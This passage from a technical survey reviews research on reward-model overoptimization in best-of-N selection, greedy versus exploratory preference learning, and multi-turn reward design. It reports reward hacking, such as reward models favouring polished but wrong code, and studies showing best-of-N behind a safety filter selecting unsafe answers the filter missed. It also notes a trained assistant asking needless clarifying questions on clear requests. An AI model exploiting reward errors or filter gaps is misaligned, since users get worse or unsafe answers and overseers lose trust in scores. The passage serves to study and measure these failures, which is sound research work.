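Every rank has the same weight when N = 1, but when N = 64 the top 1% of ranks have a total weight of $1-0.99^{64}$, or 47%. Nearly half of the result therefore depends on the top-ranked 1% of the base model's answers, and a test on typical answers contains very few of these.

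An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores all the others. Gui and colleagues write its effect as

$$V_{N+1}-V_N = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dr^*(u).$$

The factor $u^N$ is the probability that the first N candidates all rank below $u$, and $1-u$ is the probability that the next one ranks above $u$. Their product is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so the effect of adding a 65th candidate depends mostly on whether $r^*$ is rising or falling near the 98.5th percentile. If $r^*$ never falls, more candidates never lower the average true reward. If it rises and then falls, a developer can safely stop at the first N where another candidate would not help.

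A test with 32 candidates per prompt could easily miss a problem that is common with 1,000. Suppose the reward model is badly wrong only about the 1 in 1,000 answers it scores highest. By the same formula, best-of-32 returns such an answer 3% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time.

### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose half of the answers are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The score is the true reward plus an error that does not depend on whether the answer is right. An answer that scores 6 is either right with an error of 5 or wrong with an error of 6. The chance that it is right depends on how much rarer an error of 6 is than an error of 5.

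The table gives this chance for three kinds of error, each with a scale of 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces very large errors much more often than a normal distribution does.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 21 | nearly 100% | 73% | 55% |

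With normal errors, each further unit of error is rarer by a larger factor than the last, so a very high score is strong evidence of a right answer. Adding candidates keeps improving accuracy, though slowly. With Laplace errors, each further unit is rarer by the same factor, about 2.7 here, so accuracy levels off at 73%. With heavy-tailed errors, an enormous error is hardly rarer than a slightly smaller one, so the highest scores are almost no evidence of a right answer, and accuracy falls back towards the 50% of a random pick. Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy in this example peaks at 11 candidates.

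Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar division for policies trained to get high scores with a penalty for diverging from the base model. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while barely diverging from the base model, and still be no better than it. Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time but very occasionally gives an enormously overrated answer. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit.

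Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling-7B. Starling's scores on ordinary text from a language model looked roughly normally distributed. This offers limited reassurance because the favourable result also requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think probably fails in practice.

Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than a random pick if the errors are largest on bad answers. Suppose half of the base model's answers are right. Right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. An answer that scores 2 is right 69% of the time, but one that scores 5 is right only 12% of the time, because wrong answers' scores vary more and account for most scores that high. Best-of-4 is right about 64% of the time,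 best-of-32 56% and best-of-256 35%. With more than about 60 candidates, best-of-N is right less often than a random pick.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same contest between right and wrong answers. A second candidate helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, but the effect of very many candidates depends on which group has more extreme high scores. For normal scores, they estimate $N^\star$, the N at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one, from its logarithm:

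$$\ln N^\star = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are those for wrong ones. In the example, $N^\star$ is about 7. Yano and colleagues present $N^\star$ as a rough scale, not the exact optimum. To use it without graded answers, they fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the group with the higher mean contains the right answers.

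### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues then tested real answers from a public collection. Four base models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, generated the answers, with 32 for each prompt. The tasks were mathematics, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, short Python programs, and instructions with checkable requirements. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

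For each combination, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate in six combinations, all on the Python programs.

| Reward model | How often it ranked a right program above a wrong one | Best N | Accuracy lost at N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
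| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

All six failures were among the 13 combinations that involve code, so the failure rate was nearly half for code, compared with 9% across all 65 combinations. The overall rate therefore understates the risk for a coding assistant. Using a large reward model did not prevent failures either, since they also occurred with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters.

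Most of these failures also differ from the pattern Gao and colleagues described, in which quality rises and then falls as candidates are added. Four of the six reward models ranked wrong programs above right ones more often than not, so adding even a second candidate made a correct answer less likely. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The highest-scoring wrong programs tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include a written description of the function.

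The base model mattered too. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, the four that Eurus ranked highest were 13 points more accurate than average, but among those written by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were 13 points less accurate. The other five reward models also did well with some base models and badly with others. A developer who changes the base model therefore needs to test the reward model again.

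Gui and colleagues used their comparison to make a rule for limiting N. They split the prompts into two halves and checked the accuracy of the top four answers on one half. If those answers were less accurate than average, they used the N that had worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. On the other half of the prompts, the rule raised accuracy by 9.2 points for the six failing combinations and by 0.9 points over all 65. A version of soft best-of-N that used ranks instead of raw scores did about as well. For four of the six failing combinations, the best N was 1, which means ignoring the reward model.

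The researchers also generated 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics problems and scored them with four newer reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, no decline by N = 256 was statistically clear. When they were given only the answer, one of them did best at N = 4 and lost 6 points by N = 256 on the harder set of problems. Putting a placeholder where the question had been nearly eliminated the decline, so the changed format may have caused more of it than the missing question did.

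### Selection behind a safety filter

Many systems use a safety filter to remove answers that look harmful, then return the highest-scoring answer that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this can favour unsafe answers that the filter missed. If 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, best-of-500 returns an unsafe answer 99% of the time.

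Their main experiment used 714 prompts that ask for harmful content, with 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier decided which of the selected answers were really unsafe. With one candidate, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 candidates, the result depended on the reward model:

| Reward model | Unsafe answers at N = 256 | No safe answer passed the filter | An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones |
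|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver (2024) | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork V2 (2025) | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Both cases used the same candidates and filter, so the difference comes entirely from how the two reward models ranked the answers. That difference may not be due to age, however. Beaver's developers trained it to score helpfulness and trained a separate model to score harm, so Beaver's training would have done little to lower its scores for helpful but dangerous answers.

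Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of inference-time pessimism. It limited the damage with Beaver but not with Skywork, whose high scores tended to indicate good answers. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-N.

### Tests that predict overoptimization

A developer would like to find a bad reward model without generating hundreds of answers to every test prompt. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 designs for such a test. They first measured overoptimization directly for 14 reward models by running best-of-N with up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. They defined overoptimization as the area between the curves for score and true reward, divided by the area under the curve for true reward. They then checked how well each of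 the 16 tests predicted it.

The worst design copied a popular benchmark, which pairs a solution written by a person with a wrong one from an early version of GPT-4. Its scores explained 3% of the variation between reward models for one base model and 1% for the other. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of machine-written ones, so a reward model could often tell the two apart by style. The best design used three right and three wrong answers from various language models and counted a success only when a right answer outscored all the wrong ones. Its scores explained 94% and 84% of the variation.

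These results fit with those of Gui and colleagues, who found that ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting N would help about as well as their own measure of the top ranks did. They measured accuracy on many answers to each prompt, written by the base models under test. A measure based only on the spread of the highest scores, without any grades, did worse than guessing. Starling shows why, because its scores looked harmless to Kwa and colleagues even though it scored wrong programs higher than right ones. This is also a problem for the method of Yano and colleagues, which would treat Starling's higher-scoring group of programs as the right ones.

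Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test only because it predicts overoptimization well. One test design that predicted it very well was worse than another at predicting how a language model would perform after reinforcement learning. Their measure also counts inflated scores as overoptimization even if accuracy is still rising, so a high value does not by itself mean that more candidates make the answer worse.

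### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in N. Gui and colleagues' public collection stops at 32 candidates, while the GSM8K experiments in which selecting with a small reward model did worse than not selecting used 8,192. Yu and colleagues describe two phases. In the first, the score is a good guide, and in the second, N is large enough to include unusual answers that the reward model misjudges. A study that stops at N = 32 may cover only the first phase.

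Better reward models seem to delay the second phase and are probably the main reason recent studies of mathematics find so little harm. The failures on code show that this improvement does not automatically carry over to other tasks. Those failures came from reward models released by 2024, so today's reward models could fail much less often.

The kind of task also affects what researchers can measure. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, but for open conversation, Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge. If the judge and the reward model that ranks the answers both overrate long or flattering ones, their shared mistake will appear as an improvement, so these experiments may understate the harm that people would notice.

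Finally, best-of-N searches by random sampling, which limits what it can find. Kwa and colleagues used an optimization method to look for text that Starling would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the base model would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, so no realistic number of random samples would include it. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step search can move towards high scores, so a reward model that is safe with best-of-64 may not be safe with those methods. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such a search would exploit a filter's mistakes more strongly, but they did not test this.

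The evidence supports using a few dozen candidates with a good reward model for checkable tasks other than code. For code, a developer should first grade a sample of answers from the actual base model, because even a second candidate can make the answer worse.

None of these studies had people judge the answers that best-of-N selected in open conversation as N grew into the hundreds or thousands. The Python tasks were short functions, so the failure rate on changes to a large program is unknown. The studies also scored single answers to single prompts, so they don't cover agents that select an action at every step or conversations in which one bad selection affects the next.

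## Whether a system learns enough without deliberate exploration

In the help-service example, a greedy rule got stuck on the worse of two replies 12% of the time, because after one unlucky result it never showed the better reply again. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that also follow their current estimates but keep some probability on every answer. It proves that these systems learn efficiently without any bonus for uncertainty.

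### How a penalty keeps every answer in use

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P_1),$$

where rewards run from 0 to 1 and a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. The solution is the exponential policy from earlier sections, with $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. Its multipliers $e^{\eta r(y)}$ lie between 1 and $e^\eta$, and so does the average multiplier that it divides by, so

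$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi(y)}{P_1(y)} \le e^{\eta}.$$

The lower limit prevents the system from getting stuck on a wrong estimate. Suppose that after an unlucky start, the help service estimates the value of the standard reply as 1 and the unusual one as 0, and the base model writes both equally often. With $\eta = 1$, the system still shows the unusual reply to 27% of users and soon corrects its estimates. With $\eta = 10$, it shows that reply to only one user in 22,000.

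In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the base model, and a rater picks the better one. The algorithm refits its reward model to all the comparisons so far and computes the next policy from the new scores. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, under both the Bradley–Terry model and more general preferences.

The proof relies on the penalized objective being flat near its maximum, where a small change in the policy hardly affects it. An error in the scores therefore lowers the objective by only about $\eta$ times the error squared. The average squared error after $t$ comparisons shrinks roughly like $1/t$, so total regret over $T$ comparisons grows roughly like $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T$, which is about $\ln T$. Without the penalty, choosing a wrong answer adds its full gap in reward to the regret, and the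 usual worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt T$.

But this regret compares the system with the best policy *under the penalty*, which also randomizes. If the two replies work for 60% and 80% of users, the best policy with $\eta = 1$ shows the better reply to only 55% of users. A system that followed it exactly would have no regret by this definition, yet it would solve 0.09 fewer problems per user than one that always showed the better reply. The greedy rule, which got stuck 12% of the time, solved 0.024 fewer problems per user.

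### How strong the penalty has to be

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) show in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* how the regret bound depends on the penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bound contains the factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$, which is about 7 for $\eta = 1$ and about 5 billion for $\eta = 10$. An algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty avoids the exponential factor, but its bound contains the *eluder dimension* $d$, which roughly measures how often a new answer can reveal something that earlier data did not settle. This dimension can be very large for flexible reward models.

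Wang and colleagues prove a bound for greedy sampling that does not contain $d$. Ignoring constants, it is lower than the bound for the exploring algorithm when

$$e^{2\eta}\ln T < d.$$

Over 5,000 rounds, that requires $d$ to exceed about 63 when $\eta = 1$ and about 3,400 when $\eta = 3$. A small simulation with three prompts and three answers followed the same pattern. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the exploring algorithm outperformed it as the penalty weakened.

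Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests that a similar factor is, by proving that a closely related method can fail. That method trains a language model directly on comparisons between answers drawn from the current policy. In a problem with only two answers, where the base model rarely writes the better one, every policy the method produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{\eta/8}$ rounds can fall short of the optimum by at least 1/8. That is only 74 rounds for $\eta = 40$, but 134,000 for $\eta = 100$. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar failure for preferences that no single score can represent.

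These failures happen because raters cannot judge an answer they never see. Choosing comparisons well reduces the number of ratings needed, but someone still has to generate the good answers. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that coverage also limits how quickly any algorithm can find good answers by sampling from a language model, however it uses the feedback.

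### Learning which answer is best

A developer who plans to return the top-ranked answer does not need the exact probabilities of the best randomized policy. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, therefore measures only the true reward lost by returning the answer that the learned reward model ranks highest among everything the base model can write. Kang calls this loss *temperature-zero regret*. Best-of-N approaches this top-ranked answer as N grows.

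| What counts as a loss | Total over $T$ rounds of online learning | Loss after $n$ comparisons of base-model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the best randomized policy (Wu and colleagues) | Grows like $\log T$ | Falls like $1/n$ |
| A wrong top-ranked answer (Kang) | Stays below a fixed limit | Falls like $e^{-cn}$ |

Majority voting shows why the second row is so much better. Suppose raters prefer the better of two answers 60% of the time. A majority of 101 votes picks the wrong answer about 2% of the time, and a majority of 401 votes about 0.003%. After 401 votes, the estimated preference is still a few percentage points off, so a policy that depends on its exact value is slightly wrong, but the ranking is almost certainly right.

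Kang's proof extends this argument to reward models. Any reward model whose top-ranked answers are bad must predict raters' choices worse than the true reward does, by at least some fixed amount. The chance that it still fits $n$ observed comparisons best falls exponentially with $n$. The total expected loss over all rounds is therefore finite, even if learning continues forever.

In Kang's simulation, which had six possible answers, the loss from returning the top-ranked answer fell to almost zero within 100 rounds. When the comparisons were collected in advance, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a $1/n$ curve. It explained 88% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, compared with 66% for the $1/n$ curve.

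### What the guarantees assume

Both papers assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. If raters overrate length, or if users want different things, more comparisons increase the system's confidence in a wrong ranking. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove regret bounds that include a term for this mismatch, but their algorithms score uncertain answers optimistically instead of choosing greedily.

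Kang also assumes that the best answer to every prompt leads all the others by a fixed margin. The exponential rate depends heavily on this margin. If raters preferred the better answer 51% of the time instead of 60%, a majority vote would need about a hundred times as many votes to be equally reliable. The condition was also hard to meet in Kang's simulation, which generated random problems until one had a gap of at least 0.2 between the top two answers for all 20,000 prompts. It rejected 46 problems before accepting the 47th.

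A language model can nearly always rephrase its best answer into one that is almost as good, so the margin condition probably fails for real conversations. Confusing two such answers does little harm, because their rewards are nearly equal. Cases where the best answer is much better but rare are more worrying. If the base model writes it once in a million samples, only one random pair in 500,000 includes it. Kang's exponential rate still holds in principle, but the constant $c$ may be so small that the guarantee is useless.

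The guarantees also require exact optimization, meaning the system always finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons and then samples from exactly the policy it implies. Training a large neural network does not ensure either. Kang's own simulation used an approximate optimizer, and one of its possible reward functions gave all six answers the same reward, so it illustrates the theorems without satisfying all their conditions.

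Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Wu and colleagues' limit of 0 to 1 on rewards also means that no answer can beat another more than 73% of the time, whereas a correct sum should beat an incorrect one almost always. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that comparing the current policy with the base model provides little information once the current policy nearly always wins. In their test of ordinary online training, drawing both answers from the current policy gave a 91.2% win rate against the base model after three rounds, compared with 89.4% when one answer came from the base model.

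### Greedy sampling still tries many answers

"Greedy" in these papers means the system uses its current scores without adjusting them for uncertainty. It still draws answers at random from the reweighted base model while it gathers feedback. Kang's bound covers the top-ranked answer the system would return and leaves out the losses from the sampled answers that people judge during this process.

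This randomness can expose users to more doubtful answers than deliberate exploration does. Suppose the base model writes replies A, B and C from the spreadsheet example equally often, and the system uses their shrunk estimates of 0.68, 0.56 and 0.59. With $\eta = 1$, greedy sampling returns B 32% of the time, whereas Thompson sampling returned it 19% of the time. With $\eta = 10$, it returns B 18% of the time but returns A only 59% of the time, compared with 74% for Thompson sampling.

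Neither theorem supports gathering feedback only on the top-ranked answer, as the help service did when it got stuck. Best-of-N doesn't satisfy the theorems' conditions either, although its candidates are random. With N = 16, an answer with the base model's median score becomes about 2,000 times rarer than under the base model, while a penalty with $\eta = 1$ can make an answer at most 2.7 times rarer. So if the reward model underrates an answer, best-of-16 will provide very little feedback that could correct the mistake.

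### Why active exploration can still save ratings

In Wu and colleagues' simulation, which had six answers and $\eta = 1$, greedy sampling and optimistic exploration had similar regret, though greedy sampling did slightly worse in later rounds. But Asghari and colleagues reported that exploration reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of ten.

Part of that saving came from continual updating. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show why updating helps so much by itself. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy writes good answers more often, so the next batch is more informative. In their model, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ then grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case if all the answers come from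 the base model. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, those factors are about 5 and 10,000. But the first batch must already contain enough good answers, so updating does not solve the problem of an answer the base model almost never writes.

Deliberate exploration also had little room to improve results in the simulations. In Kang's version, the base model wrote each of the six answers equally often, so each answer appeared in almost a third of random pairs. A language model can write a huge number of answers, many of them near-duplicates, and a random pair may teach the system almost nothing. Choosing pairs carefully avoids wasting ratings on uninformative ones. This can reduce the number of ratings needed even when random pairs already give a logarithmic regret bound, because regret can grow at the same rate in two systems when one needs ten times as many ratings as the other.

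Asghari and colleagues also use a different penalty, based on distance from a running average of the language model's own recent parameters. This average moves as the model learns, so the policy can drift far from the original base model, and the lower limit of $e^{-\eta}$ is no longer guaranteed for any answer.

When training already updates the policy, exploration sometimes adds little measured benefit. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. Ordinary online training reached a win rate of 72.4%, the method from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* reached 73.0%, and their own exploration method reached 73.3%. Both exploration methods also produced answers about 4% longer on a separate benchmark, so a judge biased toward longer answers could account for some of the gain.

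Together, these results suggest that ordinary random sampling often suffices when the base model already writes good answers fairly frequently. Deliberate exploration helps more when ratings are expensive or good answers are rare.

### When to avoid an uncertain answer and when to seek it

Pessimistic algorithms lower the scores of uncertain answers, and optimistic ones raise them. Wu and colleagues note that pessimism is the dominant approach for learning from a fixed dataset, while optimism is among the most widely used approaches when a system can gather new feedback. The preferred approach depends on the setting because new feedback changes which mistakes persist.

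With a fixed dataset, the system keeps returning an overrated answer and doing harm, because no new evidence lowers the answer's score. When the system gets feedback on the answers it returns, underrated answers are the more lasting mistakes, because it rarely returns them. Optimism about uncertain rewards leads the system to try these answers. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* explains that an optimistic choice either earns a high reward or provides useful information.

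A system can follow both pieces of advice for reply B. It subtracts two standard deviations from each shrunk estimate when it answers a user and adds two when it selects answers for raters, as shown in the table.

| Reply | Estimate | Value when answering a user | Value when selecting for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (standard fix) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| B (long, unusual answer) | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
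| C (clarifying question) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Sending a user B instead of A lowers the expected reward by 0.12 and has no benefit unless the system learns from the result. A paid rater's comparison of A and B can improve later choices without giving any user a worse answer.

In the earlier calculation, trying B 36 times on users lowered total expected reward by 4.3. That is small compared with the gain of about 110 over 10,000 later messages, so the main reason to test B on raters instead is to spare users the loss.

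### Learning from raters and learning from users

Exploring only with raters, as Asghari and colleagues did with simulated ones, works well if raters judge answers the way users would. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers sometimes reach opposite verdicts, which suggests that a change of judge between training and use is less rare in practice than Chen and colleagues believe. Their own results also changed somewhat with the judge. In their experiments, the method from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* beat ordinary online training according to the reward model used in training, but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, which uses a different judge (8.21 against 8.28).

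Raters also miss what happens after the answer. Someone rating spreadsheet replies usually cannot open the user's file and check whether the total is now right. Suppose raters value B at 0.45 on average because they dislike its length, although B would be worth 0.80 to users. More ratings would increase the system's confidence in A, and choosing A would lose users 0.12 in value on every message. Only evidence from users, or a test that runs the suggested fix, could reveal the mistake.

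If a developer does experiment on users, a minimum-performance rule can limit the total loss of reward. For example, the rule might require the total reward to stay within 1% of what always sending A would earn. If A is worth 0.68, that allows an average loss of 0.0068 per message. Before the system knows anything about B, it should allow for B being worthless, which would mean losing 0.68 on each trial. It can therefore try B once in every 100 messages, so 36 trials take 3,600 messages. If early results show that B is worth at least 0.34, each trial loses at most 0.34 and the system can try B twice as often. The developer needs a reliable estimate of A's value to apply the rule, which slows learning most at the start, when the system knows little about B.

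A limit on the average loss still allows a serious loss for one person. If B might delete data, a developer should exclude it from user experiments, even if the average loss would be tiny. For less risky answers, the system could show the standard fix, A, beside B, label B as experimental, and let the user choose. But people who volunteer to try B may differ from those who refuse. Someone with a spare hour may test B while an accountant with a deadline takes A, so the results could overstate how well B works for people in a hurry.

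## Whether scores for single replies predict how a conversation ends

In the spreadsheet example, the standard fix (A) earns a higher immediate reward than the clarifying question (C) but can lead to a worse conversation. To find out how much this matters in practice, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same reward, changing only how many later turns the reward covers. Few experiments do this. Most compare a model trained on whole conversations with one that had no further training, so they can't separate the effect of the longer horizon from other improvements due to the training.

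### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained an assistant on what they call a multiturn-aware reward. Suppose the conversation so far is $h$, the user's goal is $g$ and the assistant is considering reply $m$. The reward is the average score of the conversations that might follow:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right].$$

Here $f$ is one possible continuation and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation, so this is a Q-value with all the reward at the end. To estimate it, the researchers simulated three continuations for each reply, each up to two turns long, and averaged their scores.

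The conversation score starts with success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. A language model adds up to 1 point for how well the assistant engages the user. A length penalty then subtracts up to 1 point. In coding and mathematics, the penalty is 0.0005 points per token, or half a point for 1,000 tokens.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It was given the goal but instructed to make vague requests at first, put in little effort and occasionally get things wrong. The tasks were to recreate 100 published articles and solve 600 programming problems and 200 hard mathematics problems. The table compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and uses the CollabLLM variant behind the paper's headline figures.

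| Task | No further training | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the article, BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (problems solved) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the prompted model, but the absolute gains are small. In mathematics, CollabLLM solved 33 problems and the prompted model solved 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. CollabLLM's interactivity score rose by 46%, but training rewarded interactivity directly, so the increase is weak evidence that conversations ended better.

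Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of looking ahead in a smaller experiment on the document task. They trained versions of the model with the same reward for success, engagement and brevity, but had them look zero, one, two or three turns ahead. The versions that looked ahead produced documents closer to the target, in shorter and more interactive conversations, than the one that didn't. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and computation. A version trained on a language model's rating of each reply's helpfulness, the nearest equivalent of an ordinary reward model, also did worse than those that looked ahead. This is good evidence that looking ahead can help, but it comes from one task with one simulated user.

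A coding example from the CollabLLM paper shows how a one-turn score goes wrong. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote complete code that also put everything in lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM asked about such choices before writing anything. The complete code got the higher helpfulness rating, but the questions scored much higher on the reward with two turns of look-ahead, because the user's answers led to code that passed every test.

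Training a model to look ahead in a conversation can also make it ask for clarification too often. On a separate test of questions about short stories, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also did so on 28% of the clear questions, compared with 10% for the untrained model.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. According to their summary, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. The satisfaction figure matches the percentage-point gap in how many participants rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, which was 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the untrained model. The shares who rated it 8 or higher were almost level,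 at 91.4% and 88.5%.

Participants also rated the interaction every three turns. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. Anyone judging the untrained model by an early rating would have overestimated how well the rest of the conversation would go. But ratings also rose for the model that was only prompted to ask questions, so the rise did not require training with look-ahead.

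This study can't show how much the longer horizon contributed, because no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards. Such a model might also have learned to write better documents in less time. The rules also favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges and were instructed to answer the assistant's questions. Real users might leave when the assistant asks a question, but participants earned $10 for finishing the conversation, which gave them a good reason to stay.

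### Training on choices made with look-ahead

A cleaner test comes from the router, the system that chooses which language model answers each message. In the simulations described earlier, searching through continuations beat choosing the best immediate result. Zhang and colleagues also trained one small router to imitate the search and another to imitate the one-turn choices. Neither needed simulations when in use, so a real system could run either.

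Across three kinds of conversation, the best single Qwen model completed 77.6% of users' checklists. The router trained on one-turn choices reached 79.8%, and the router trained with look-ahead reached 83.3%, so looking ahead during training contributed more than half of the gain over the single model. The look-ahead router beat the best single model by about 4 points on general conversations, but by only 2 points on legal and financial ones that its training had left out.

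The difference between horizons also appears with larger models. When choosing among GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, one-turn selection with a simulated user completed 91.8% of the checklists, while the search completed 96.1%.

### Scores that measure progress

In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that one-turn scores can work quite well for emotional support if they measure the right thing, even though a comforting reply may do nothing for the underlying problem.

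In one simulation, a judge tracks three of the user's needs, roughly to be understood, comforted and helped forward. It represents them as a point in space, where the origin means that the assistant has met all of them. The immediate reward for a reply is how much closer it brings the user to the origin. If the distance falls from 5 to 3, the reply earns 2. Without discounting, the rewards for a whole conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the scores for single replies sum exactly to the outcome as the judge measures it.

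The researchers used this reward in different ways to train models, then tested them on 30 difficult cases. The table shows the models' scores.

| Training signal for each reply | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| Total for the whole conversation, the same for every reply | 33.7 | 28.2 |
| Immediate progress only | 38.5 | 50.8 |
| Discounted progress from this reply onwards | 36.1 | 54.5 |
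| Equal mix of immediate and later progress | 41.5 | 58.2 |

Immediate progress alone produced 89% of the full improvement for one model and 83% for the other. It did better than the long-run signal on Qwen3-8B and worse on Qwen2.5-7B. The mixture was best for both models, so the later turns contained useful information. The versions also differed in how they scaled the rewards before training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the horizon.

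The weak results in the second row illustrate how hard it is to tell which replies contributed to a good ending. Giving every reply equal credit also rewards the bad ones.

Helpfulness ratings for single replies don't add up to a conversation's outcome the way measurements of progress do. Someone can rate the standard spreadsheet fix highly because it is clear and complete, even if the total is still wrong afterwards. If looking ahead is impractical, a developer could instead score how much closer each reply brings the user to a correct total. Reply C would then get some credit for finding out what was wrong.

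### Learning from scarce long-term feedback

Some outcomes are too infrequent to use for training each reply. A subscriber decides whether to renew perhaps once a month, after hundreds of messages. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) use frequent short-term feedback to train a small family of policies, then use the scarce long-term feedback only to choose among them. In a numerical example where short-term feedback could determine 49 of a policy's 50 parameters, the method needed about 98% less long-term data than learning all 50 from long-term feedback.

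In one test, a language model suggested ten meals to each simulated user. The short-term reward was the relevance of each suggestion, and the long-term reward was the user's weekly return rate, which depended on both relevance and variety. The system could change the temperature, which controls how much the model varies its wording and choices.

| How the system set the temperature | Long-term reward |
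|---|---|
| Zero for everyone (best for short-term relevance) | 0.48 |
| 0.4 for everyone (best single setting) | 0.77 |
| Chosen for each user from long-term feedback | 0.86 |

About three quarters of the gain came from finding a better setting for everyone, and the rest from adapting to different users. The zero setting fails because picking the most relevant meal every day gives the user the same dinner all week, even though each suggestion is good on its own. The same problem applies to best-of-N. But Rastogi and colleagues wrote the formula for return visits themselves and included variety in it, so the test shows that their method can discover a conflict between short-term and long-term rewards, not how often real users have one.

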